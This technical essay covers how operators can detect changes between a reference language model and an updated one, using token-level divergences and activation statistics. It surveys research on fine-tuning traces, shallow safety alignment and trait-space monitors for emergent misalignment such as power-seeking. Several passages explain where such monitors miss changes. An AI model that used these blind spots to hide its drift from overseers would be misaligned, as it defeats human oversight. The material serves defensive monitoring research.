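Let $P$ be the reference model, $Q$ the current one, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response, with $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Both models receive the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, and each computes its next-token distribution:

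$$p_t = P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad D_t = D(p_t, q_t)$$

$D$ can be KL, JS or any other divergence. Neither model has to generate anything at this stage, because a model given a finished text computes its distributions and activations at all positions in one pass. This procedure is called teacher forcing.

Outsiders can measure next-token probabilities at each position of a fixed response only through an API that returns logprobs and lets the caller supply the start of the response. They have to send a separate request for each position, so a response of 1,000 tokens uses about 500,000 input tokens, not counting the prompt.

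### Why the text must stay the same

In the experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, responses from one unchanged model split at a point where most continued with "Queens" and a few with "New York City". At the next position, the model will probably assign the highest probability to a comma after "Queens", and to "York" after "New". These two distributions hardly overlap, so their JS divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69, even though the model is the same. After a split, differences between two responses reflect the different preceding text as well as any difference between the models.

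Responses from two models diverge early even when the models are very similar. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, compressed the open-weight model Qwen3-8B from 16 to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. They had the original model answer 15 prompts with greedy decoding, fed its answers to the compressed model, and checked whether both models ranked the same token highest at each position. The models disagreed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If disagreements were independent and equally likely at every position, two responses generated separately would have only a 15% chance of matching for the first 100 tokens.

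The disagreements were evenly spread. Their average position was 235, and an even spread over responses of these lengths would give 233. Helcig and colleagues conclude that quantisation errors do not compound over longer sequences. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the compressed model always continued from the original model's text and its own mistakes could not affect later predictions.

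### Whose text to use

In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed the small model Qwen3-0.6B to 2.79 bits per weight and trained it to match the original's next-token distributions on fixed texts. They then had both versions answer 200 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with each version continuing from its own text. The compressed model used up its token budget without finishing on 95% of the problems, against 27% for the original, and 70% of its responses ended in a repeated eight-word sequence, against 12%. The two versions had finished similar shares of their responses for the first few dozen tokens, and the gap appeared after that.

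An operator would never reach those loops on the reference model's text. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time, opening with "I", and opens with "Sure" the other 1%. The current model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time. The two models agree after "I", but at one position after "Sure" their KL divergence is 2 in either direction. This position contributes $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$ to the average on the reference model's text and $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ on the current model's text.

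The choice of text also determines which divergence the positions add up to. In an appendix to *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the rule for KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big]$$

The left side is the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. The right side can be estimated from a sample of responses from $P$, and this estimate varies less than one that compares only the log probabilities of the sampled tokens. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ should therefore be computed on text from the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ on text from the current model. JS divergences can't simply be summed across positions in this way, because the correct weighting of the two models at each position depends on how likely each was to write the preceding text.

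Reference text takes less work to use because the operator stores the responses and the reference distributions once, and each later check takes one pass of the current model over the same positions. Text from the current model is new at every check, so the operator must keep the old model available to score it. *RATIO* (2026), a study of compressed reasoning models, does this by having the compressed model write the response and the full-precision model evaluate the same prefixes. Reference text is enough for a routine check that something has changed, but an operator who wants to know how the current model goes wrong needs some text from that model.

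### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues measured where in a response reinforcement learning changes a model. In this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and successful attempts become more probable. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions. One was trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a more restrictive method. The trained models wrote 32 responses to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and the researchers computed the JS divergence from the base model at every position.

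On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the high values at the start to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the rise at the end to answer formatting and stopping. Individual responses followed this pattern much less regularly and had high values scattered throughout.

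The researchers calculated these figures from truncated distributions, keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities added up to 0.7 (a top-p of 0.7), because the models drew their tokens from that set. Truncation can hide a large change. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 71%, with the rest on one other token, the JS divergence is 0.094, but it is zero after truncation because both distributions then contain only the leading token. Truncation can also inflate a tiny change. If the leading token falls from 71% to 69%, the second token enters the set, and truncation raises the divergence from 0.0002 to 0.12. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and again found little change at most positions, so truncation does not explain the sparsity. But an operator looking for small changes should use the full distributions, because with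 truncation, rounding noise near the cutoff could cause false alarms.

Not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. When the researchers also trained the base model with supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 responses, many more positions had high divergence. Average divergence was higher throughout the response, though still highest near the start.

They then tested whether the few changed positions matter. One model generates the response, but the other model picks the token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models). The table gives the results for AIME 2024. Its counts leave out positions where both models picked the same token.

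| Model writing the response | Model picking tokens at high-divergence positions | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing 4% of the tokens tripled the base model's accuracy, and replacing 5% removed all of SimpleRL's gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, so no single token was decisive. Most of the replacements would look harmless to a reader, yet changes at a few per cent of positions can account for the whole difference between a weak model and a much stronger one.

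At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. An API that returns logprobs for only the top five tokens would therefore usually include the tokens whose ranks changed.

### Are the first tokens special?

Researchers noticed that training affects some positions more than others before they had these measurements. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with versions trained to be helpful and safe. At each position, it takes the trained model's preferred token and finds that token's rank in the base model's distribution. The position is "unshifted" if the token also ranks first there, and "marginal" or "shifted" if it ranks lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same method to reasoning models and reports that 78.9%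 of positions were unshifted after supervised fine-tuning and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning again changed fewer positions. Ranks are easy to interpret, but they miss any change in probability that doesn't reorder the tokens.

Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training had mainly altered the first few tokens of a response. They took 330 harmful requests, obtained a harmful answer to each from a modified GPT-3.5 Turbo, and computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of these answers. In both pairs, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. A safety-trained model would rarely write such answers itself, so using prewritten ones shows how the models differ once a harmful answer is under way, which normal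 traffic would seldom reveal.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples and measured how far it diverged from the model before fine-tuning, this time on the fine-tuned model's own responses. The divergence was again largest at the first tokens, after only a few training steps.

Later training methods can affect tokens deeper in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with a newer, staged method, compared with 3.3 with a standard one. An operator who monitored only the opening tokens because of the 2024 result would miss much of such a method's effect.

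Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones throughout the response. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions and checked how often smaller models preferred a different token. For smaller models not trained to reason, the disagreement rate fell steeply to about 0.2, then climbed back to about 0.3 as the response went on. For a small reasoning model it stayed low throughout, so size alone does not explain the rebound. Disagreements were most common at the start of sentences, and the rate dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 within a few tokens. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" accounted for many of them.

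Quantisation affects similar words. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko et al., 2026) compared a reasoning model with its 3-bit version on identical prefixes. The tokens with the highest average KL divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and those with the lowest were mathematical symbols and formatting. The divergence at a position had a correlation of 0.92 with the original model's entropy at that position. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens.

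Calculating entropy requires only the reference model, so an operator could use it to choose positions before anything changes. This would work well for quantisation but less well for retraining, where Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also changed many tokens the base model had been confident about.

### How to summarise the positions

A response of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 divergences, which have to be summarized in one number or a few for an alarm. Taking the mean dilutes sparse changes. If 2% of positions shift by a JS divergence of 0.3 and the rest do not change, the mean is $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$, the same as if every position had shifted by 0.006. The table compares the two cases, with the sparse change placed in the first 20 tokens.

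| Summary | First 20 of 1,000 positions shift by 0.3 | All positions shift by 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 0.006 |
| 99th percentile | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Share of positions above 0.1 | 2% | 0% |
| Mean of positions 1–20 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Mean of positions 21–1,000 | 0 | 0.006 |

A small mean can still be easy to detect. If numerical noise gave each position's divergence a standard deviation of 0.02, independently of the others, the mean of 1,000 positions would have a standard error of 0.0006, and a rise of 0.006 would stand out. Positions in the same response are not independent, so the true error is larger, but averaging over more responses reduces it. Dilution is most harmful when someone picks an alarm threshold such as 0.01 because it looks small, without measuring the noise floor.

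An upper percentile detects sparse changes if they affect enough positions. The 99th percentile, for example, responds to a change at 2% of positions but not to one at 0.5%. It is also less stable than the mean, because in a sample of 1,000 positions it depends on about ten values.

The share of positions where the change exceeds a threshold is easier to explain, but it ignores smaller changes. A null test can supply the threshold. The share of positions where the most probable token changes needs no threshold. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes this share as a measure of compression damage, along with the position of the first difference. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that in 16-bit arithmetic two tokens tied exactly for first place at a median of 1.2% of positions. A negligible change can reverse the order of tied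 tokens, so this share can be above zero even when the model has barely changed.

Felicio's main result concerns the choice of divergence. She compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open-weight models with their originals. The share of positions with a new top token was close to the average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}_t = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_{t,i} - q_{t,i}|$$

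The median ratio between average total variation and the share of positions where the preferred token changed was 1.05. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means that the preferred token has changed at roughly 2% of positions.

The average KL divergence does not translate directly into a number of changed tokens. For small changes, the chance of a new top token grows with the square root of the KL divergence at that position. If KL is 0.01 everywhere in one text, and 0.25 at 4% of positions and zero elsewhere in another, both texts average 0.01. But the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the second should have about a fifth as many changed tokens. When Felicio compared results from different models and texts, KL ranked the two copies in the wrong order by number of changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. With one original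 model and one set of texts, KL was wrong in only 0.2% of pairs.

An operator who always uses the same reference model and stored texts can rely on average KL to rank changes by size. Total variation is better for comparing results from different prompts or models. However, Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that the relation may not hold there.

Computing separate statistics for bands of positions, such as 1–20, 21–200 and the rest, shows where in the response a change occurs. In the table, the mean of the first band is 50 times the overall mean. But each extra band adds a test, and five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Correcting for this makes each test less sensitive.

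Data also become scarce at late positions. When Helcig and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, half of its reasoning traces ended within 1,548 tokens, and only a tenth reached 3,993. A sample of 100 responses would therefore leave about ten for the positions beyond 4,000. Wrong answers would be overrepresented among those ten, because the model used 2.4 times as many reasoning tokens when its final answer was wrong. If the operator measures on the current model's text and responses become longer, the mix of problems in a late band will change, and the band's average can move for that reason alone. Measuring on stored reference text avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

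Meng and colleagues divide each token's position by the length of the response, so every response contributes to every band. This lines up the endings, but puts token 50 of a short answer in the same band as token 2,000 of a long one. Counting in tokens, with some bands measured from the start and one from the end, would line up both the beginnings and the endings.

### First token or whole response?

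Two models given the same prompt have the same context at the first position of the response, so even a user who sees only text can compare them fairly there, using one output token per request. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues easily found border inputs for most of the endpoints they tested, and with these inputs their text-only test performed about as well as the best methods that use logprobs.

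Testing the first token can reveal that a model's weights have changed, but it reveals little about the consequences. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a compressed Qwen3-0.6B model that failed to finish 95% of its MATH-500 solutions. Compression had altered weights throughout the model, so a sensitive first-token test would probably have detected the change, but it could not have shown that the model would leave so many solutions unfinished.

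With a reasoning model, an outsider loses most of the advantage. Many services hide the reasoning trace $z$, and the first visible token $y_1$ comes after it:

$$P(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y_1 \mid x, z)$$

Each request produces a different reasoning trace, so the context of the first visible token is no longer fixed. The token's distribution across requests is an average over all traces, and it may not change noticeably if most traces still lead to the same answer. Reaching the token also takes more compute. In the GSM8K experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,051 reasoning tokens before its visible answer began.

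The length of the trace is a possible substitute where the API reports it. Uniform 4-bit quantisation lengthened Qwen3-8B's average trace to 2,111 tokens, while accuracy barely changed (94.1% before, 94.6% after). Trace lengths for the same question varied by about 19% between runs, so detecting a 3% increase with 80% power would take roughly 630 responses in each window. Severe damage is much easier to detect. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit quantisation lengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens and reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%.

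An operator can read the trace and compute $D_t$ along it as on any other text. Checking the first token of the trace takes little compute and can be done often, while a smaller number of complete responses can show where a change appears. Reasoning models differ most at the beginnings of sentences, so those positions are worth measuring as a separate band.

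## Which layers and activation statistics should be tracked?

An operator can monitor activations as well as the next-token distribution, but there are too many activations to keep. At 16 bits per number, the activations of a 32-layer model can take up 262 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. The operator therefore has to choose a few layers and token positions, and a statistic that reduces the vectors to a handful of numbers.

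Let $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ when the model reads text $x$. If the old and new versions of a model read the same text, every old activation has a new counterpart, and the operator can compute paired differences:

$$\delta_{\ell,t}(x) = h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}(x)$$

Pairing measurements by prompt removes the variation between prompts. In ordinary traffic, the two windows contain different requests, so the operator can compare only distributions, and input drift affects the result.

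The last token of the prompt is a popular place to measure activations, because its activation can reflect the whole prompt and the model computes it before generating anything. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so if every prompt opens with the same special token, that activation is the same for all of them, apart from rounding. A change there that is too large to be rounding must be model drift rather than a change in what people are asking, but it doesn't show how the model now handles particular requests.

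Averaging activations over all positions (mean pooling) gives one vector per text, but it dilutes local changes, as averaging divergences does. If the pooled text is a response, both model versions should again process the same stored text.

### What each statistic detects

The simplest statistic is the mean shift, the distance $\lVert \mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}} \rVert$ between the average activations in the two windows. A projection $\mu \cdot d$ keeps only the part of the mean that lies along a chosen direction $d$ of length 1. It is easier to interpret, but movement at right angles to $d$ leaves it unchanged. The Fréchet distance also compares the covariance matrices $\Sigma$, which record how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together:

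$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

A fourth option is to train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones and test it on activations it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% means it found no difference.

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. The first is positive for medical requests and negative for programming requests, and a positive value in the second leads later layers to produce a refusal. Half the requests are medical. The old model produces $(1, 1)$ for medical requests and $(-1, -1)$ for programming requests. After an update it produces $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so it now refuses the programming requests and answers the medical ones.

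| Statistic | Result | Detects the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0 | No |
| Mean projection on either dimension | 0 before and after | No |
| Variance of each dimension | 1 before and after | No |
| Covariance of the two dimensions | From 1 to −1 | Yes |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 | Yes |
| Logistic regression, old against new | 50% accuracy | No |
| Cosine between paired activations | 0 | Yes |
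| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 1 | No |

Logistic regression fails because it is linear, and with equal means its best fit gives both dimensions zero weight. A classifier that could multiply the two dimensions would separate old from new perfectly.

CKA is a common measure in research on fine-tuning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, stack one pooled vector per text into a matrix $H$ and compute $K = HH^\top$, which holds the similarity of each pair of texts. After centring,

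$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{old}} \tilde K_{\text{new}})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{old}}^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{new}}^2)}}$$

CKA equals 1 when the pattern of similarities is unchanged. In the example, medical and programming requests are still opposites after the update, so CKA is 1 even though the model's behaviour has reversed. CKA ignores any rotation or reflection of the whole space, which is useful for comparing unrelated models but a drawback in an alarm, because the later layers may not have rotated to match.

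The Fréchet distance also misses some changes, because it compares only means and covariances. For example, an activation that used to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 could now be 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and its mean and variance would be the same. The distance also takes many samples to estimate, since the covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million distinct entries.

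Real fine-tuning does more than shift the mean. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracks a model's activations for entities held out of the training data. Under standard fine-tuning, their average cosine distance from the original activations reached about 11%. The entities' neighbourhoods also changed, so the activations had not all moved together. A fixed probe set makes such changes much easier to find, because the operator can compare each prompt's activation with its earlier value.

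### Very large dimensions and the first token

Cosine and Euclidean distance are best suited to dimensions with roughly similar scales, which language models often lack. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) reports values above 2,000 in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in a hidden state were this extreme. They always appeared in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting the four values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their averages made almost no difference. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but they are nearly constant and carry little information about the text.

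At the first token, two of the activation vector's 4,096 entries average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose the other 4,094 each have a size of 0.5, and an update reverses all their signs. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.9998. The Euclidean distance is 64, the same as if only the largest entry had changed, by 2.5%.

Massive activations also interfere with mean pooling. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, where the largest has an average magnitude of 1,278. Mean pooling reduces this to about 26 over a 50-token prompt and 2.6 over a 500-token prompt, so a shift towards longer requests would look like a large change in one dimension.

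The easiest remedy is to leave out the first token and the affected punctuation. The operator can also drop the affected dimensions, which seem to stay the same when a model is fine-tuned. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version of LLaMA2-7B trained to handle images, still has its massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The set of affected tokens may be less stable. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a token develops massive activations once a single value entering a particular layer component passes a threshold. A token close to that threshold could gain or lose them after a tiny update, and its raw distance would then jump.

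A related problem is that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between ordinary tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four older models with 768 dimensions, including BERT and GPT-2, and found "rogue" dimensions with unusually large means and variances. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension supplied at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. When they removed a single dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. The dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Dropping the first token would not fix the problem, because rogue dimensions are large across many tokens.

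Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension, $z_i = (h_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 0.5, and an update moves them by 50 and 1. The raw distance is 50.01 and comes almost entirely from the first dimension. After standardising, the movements are 0.5 and 2, and most of the distance comes from the second. The values of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ must come from the reference window and stay fixed, because standardising each window by its own mean and standard deviation would erase any shift in them. Dimensions that barely vary also need a minimum $\sigma_i$, or rounding noise will dominate their standardised values.

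How much standardising matters depends on the comparison. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), cosine similarities from LLaMA2 before and after standardising had a rank correlation of 0.96 on one set of English sentences and only 0.65 on another. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) found that standardising made no noticeable difference, and suggests this is because it compared each token only with an altered version of itself. A paired probe set involves the same kind of comparison, so standardising may matter less there, at least for tokens after the first.

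An operator who tracks only the cosine similarity between raw activations might miss changes, because it can stay high when the model has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosines above 0.960 between activations before and after fine-tuning. It also passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each one as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For one training task, the cosine between these feature vectors was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. These lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because features switch on and off at thresholds, which can magnify small changes in the activations.

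### Reading the mean difference

The direction of a mean activation difference can show what a model was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a model before and after fine-tuning. It then averages the paired differences in middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five token positions.

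They interpret the five resulting vectors in two ways. First, they insert a vector into the model while it processes a prompt that asks it to repeat a token, and see which tokens it predicts. Second, they add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training instilled. With a model trained on false facts about baking, the first technique produced "Culinary", and the second made the model respond to a request for a joke with something close to a recipe.

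The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had been trained to do. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when given the activation results and five test prompts, compared with 39% when given 50 test prompts and no activation results.

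The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples shared a subject, so the model could reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the fine-tuned model's movement along the mean difference, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. Predictions on ordinary text improved for two of the three models tested.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 substantially reduced the trace, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade was no higher than the level for naming the general subject. The smallest Llama model lost its trace with 4,000 added examples, but it also learned the false facts less well.

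Broad training to make a model a good chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Most updates by a commercial provider are probably more like this than like training on 40,000 documents about cakes. The lens is therefore best suited to finding out what a narrow update contained, for example when a supplier delivers a fine-tuned model without describing its training. The mean shift can still raise an alarm when its direction is unreadable, because it may be large compared with the noise floor.

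### Projections on chosen traits

Researchers can also choose the directions in advance. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. It monitors for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

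For each trait, they write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions. This gives 150 activations on each side, all from the last prompt token at one layer. The trait's direction is the normalised difference between the two averages:

$$d_k = \frac{\bar h_k^{+} - \bar h_k^{-}}{\lVert \bar h_k^{+} - \bar h_k^{-} \rVert}$$

The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed. At each later checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and record how far the average has moved along each direction. The result is a profile of seven numbers.

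The experiments applied this method to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), fine-tuned with LoRA on several datasets. Across 48 training runs, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the final profiles. Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which alone could have produced a dominant axis, but after correcting for the overlap, the leading axis still explained between 67% and 98% of the variance.

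Nghiem and colleagues turned the profiles into an alarm by training a separate predictor for each model on runs with known rates of misaligned answers. They tested the predictors on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| Input to the predictor | Type of predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones |
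|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait projections | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait projections | Linear (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Position on the dominant axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the mean shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | Linear (ridge) | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The same type of predictor did much worse with seven random directions than with the seven traits, missing 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits helped.

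Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also come from contrasting prompts. This comparison used only one, a direction for "evil" taken from activations during generated responses. It produced many false alarms, but so did the seven traits with a linear predictor, and the two had almost the same AUC (0.939 and 0.936). The seven traits did better only with a nonlinear predictor, which could use their combinations. A persona vector for each trait might have narrowed the gap.

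Harmless fine-tuning also shifts the profile. In a matched experiment, the researchers trained models on dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Safe training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous training. An alarm based only on the amount of drift would not reliably distinguish the two kinds of training, while the predictors that used the full profile had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and a miss rate of 6.2%.

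This accuracy depends on calibration with labelled examples of harmful training. Predictors fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the same models were fully fine-tuned, because the drift reached its full size within 10 steps instead of about 60. A random forest fitted on the 7–9B models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. If the starting model was already misaligned, even recalibration did not restore a reliable alarm. A team that repeatedly fine-tunes one model with one recipe could reuse the same calibration for many runs. For a single update of an unfamiliar kind, the seven projections are better used to describe what moved than to measure danger.

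### Are middle layers the best choice?

Researchers often measure activations in the middle of the network. Minder and colleagues did so because they expected the richest representations there. But a layer that is good for reading content may not be the one an update changes most.

Zhao and colleagues compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions at every layer. In the largest, OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 for most of the network and exceeded 12 at the end. Part of this rise may come from scale, because activations become much larger in the last fifth of the layers and the mean shift does not correct for that. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because CKA and cosine similarity do correct for it and they also fell. Massive activations may exaggerate the drop in cosine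 similarity. Sun and colleagues found that they persist through the middle layers and fade in the last few, so they could keep cosine similarity high everywhere except at the end.

Other evidence points to the middle layers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise things such as private information in a model's activations, then updated the model and left the probes unchanged. Quantisation barely affected the probes at any depth, with median AUC losses of 0.002 to 0.006, while fine-tuning lowered their AUC by 0.037 to 0.057. With QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model, the losses were greatest around the middle layers. So middle layers can look stable by CKA and still change in ways that make probes perform worse. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual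 Fine-tuning* (2026) even reports that CKA was lowest in the middle layers after models were fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks.

Which layers to track also depends on the statistic, as a study of input drift in code models shows. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five small models altered code, for example with different identifiers or syntax, and compared the activations at every layer with those for the original code. They measured the average cosine similarity between activations for different inputs (anisotropy), the number of directions over which the activations spread (effective rank), and the uncertainty of predictions made from each layer (entropy). The table shows the average differences for the four 12-layer models in cases where performance got worse.

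| Change on altered code | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in anisotropy | 0.0038 | 0.0039 | 0.0094 |
| Loss of effective rank | 15.2 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Rise in entropy | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.071 |

Effective rank changed most in the early layers, and the other two statistics changed most at the end. In the fifth model, which has six layers, the loss of effective rank was 18.6 before the first layer and 0.9 after the last, while the rise in anisotropy was again largest at the end. The middle layer did not change most in any of these cases. Shi and colleagues studied altered inputs rather than updated models, and their models are small and old, so the exact pattern may not carry over to a modern chatbot. The results are still a reason to choose the statistic before choosing a layer.

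The layer that changes most during fine-tuning can differ from the one that most affects the output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on translation, question answering and sentiment classification. They estimated each component's importance from how much the output would change if its input were corrupted. The layers with the most important components were largely unrelated to those whose attention patterns and representations had changed most.

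These results support measuring several depths, for example layers 8, 16, 24 and 31 of 32, and comparing each with its own noise floor. The final vector $r$ adds little information if the operator already stores full next-token distributions, because the logits are $Wr + b$ and normally determine $r$ almost completely. Middle layers are still reasonable to use for interpreting a change after an alarm.

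### Watching directions the old model never used

Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, proposes looking where the original model's activations have no variation at all. If $H$ is the matrix of reference activations, with one row per token, its null space contains every direction $v$ for which $Hv = 0$. With a basis $V_0$ for these directions and new activations $\hat H$, the leakage is

$$\mathrm{SNL} = \frac{\lVert \hat H V_0 \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \hat H \rVert_F^2}$$

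or the share of the new activations' squared length that lies in formerly silent directions. If the old activations always had the form $(a, 0)$ and a new one is $(3, 1)$, its leakage is $1/10$. The appeal is that the reference is exactly zero, so there is no old variation to hide a small change, and the method needs neither labels nor outputs.

The paper contains no experiments, and the idea may not work as described. A reference of 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions leaves at least 3,096 directions silent because it has too few tokens to fill them, and new text would leak into these directions even if the model had not changed. With many more tokens, there may be no exactly silent directions, and the operator then has to decide how little variation counts as none. A new kind of request could also activate a silent direction, so leakage alone doesn't distinguish model drift from input drift.

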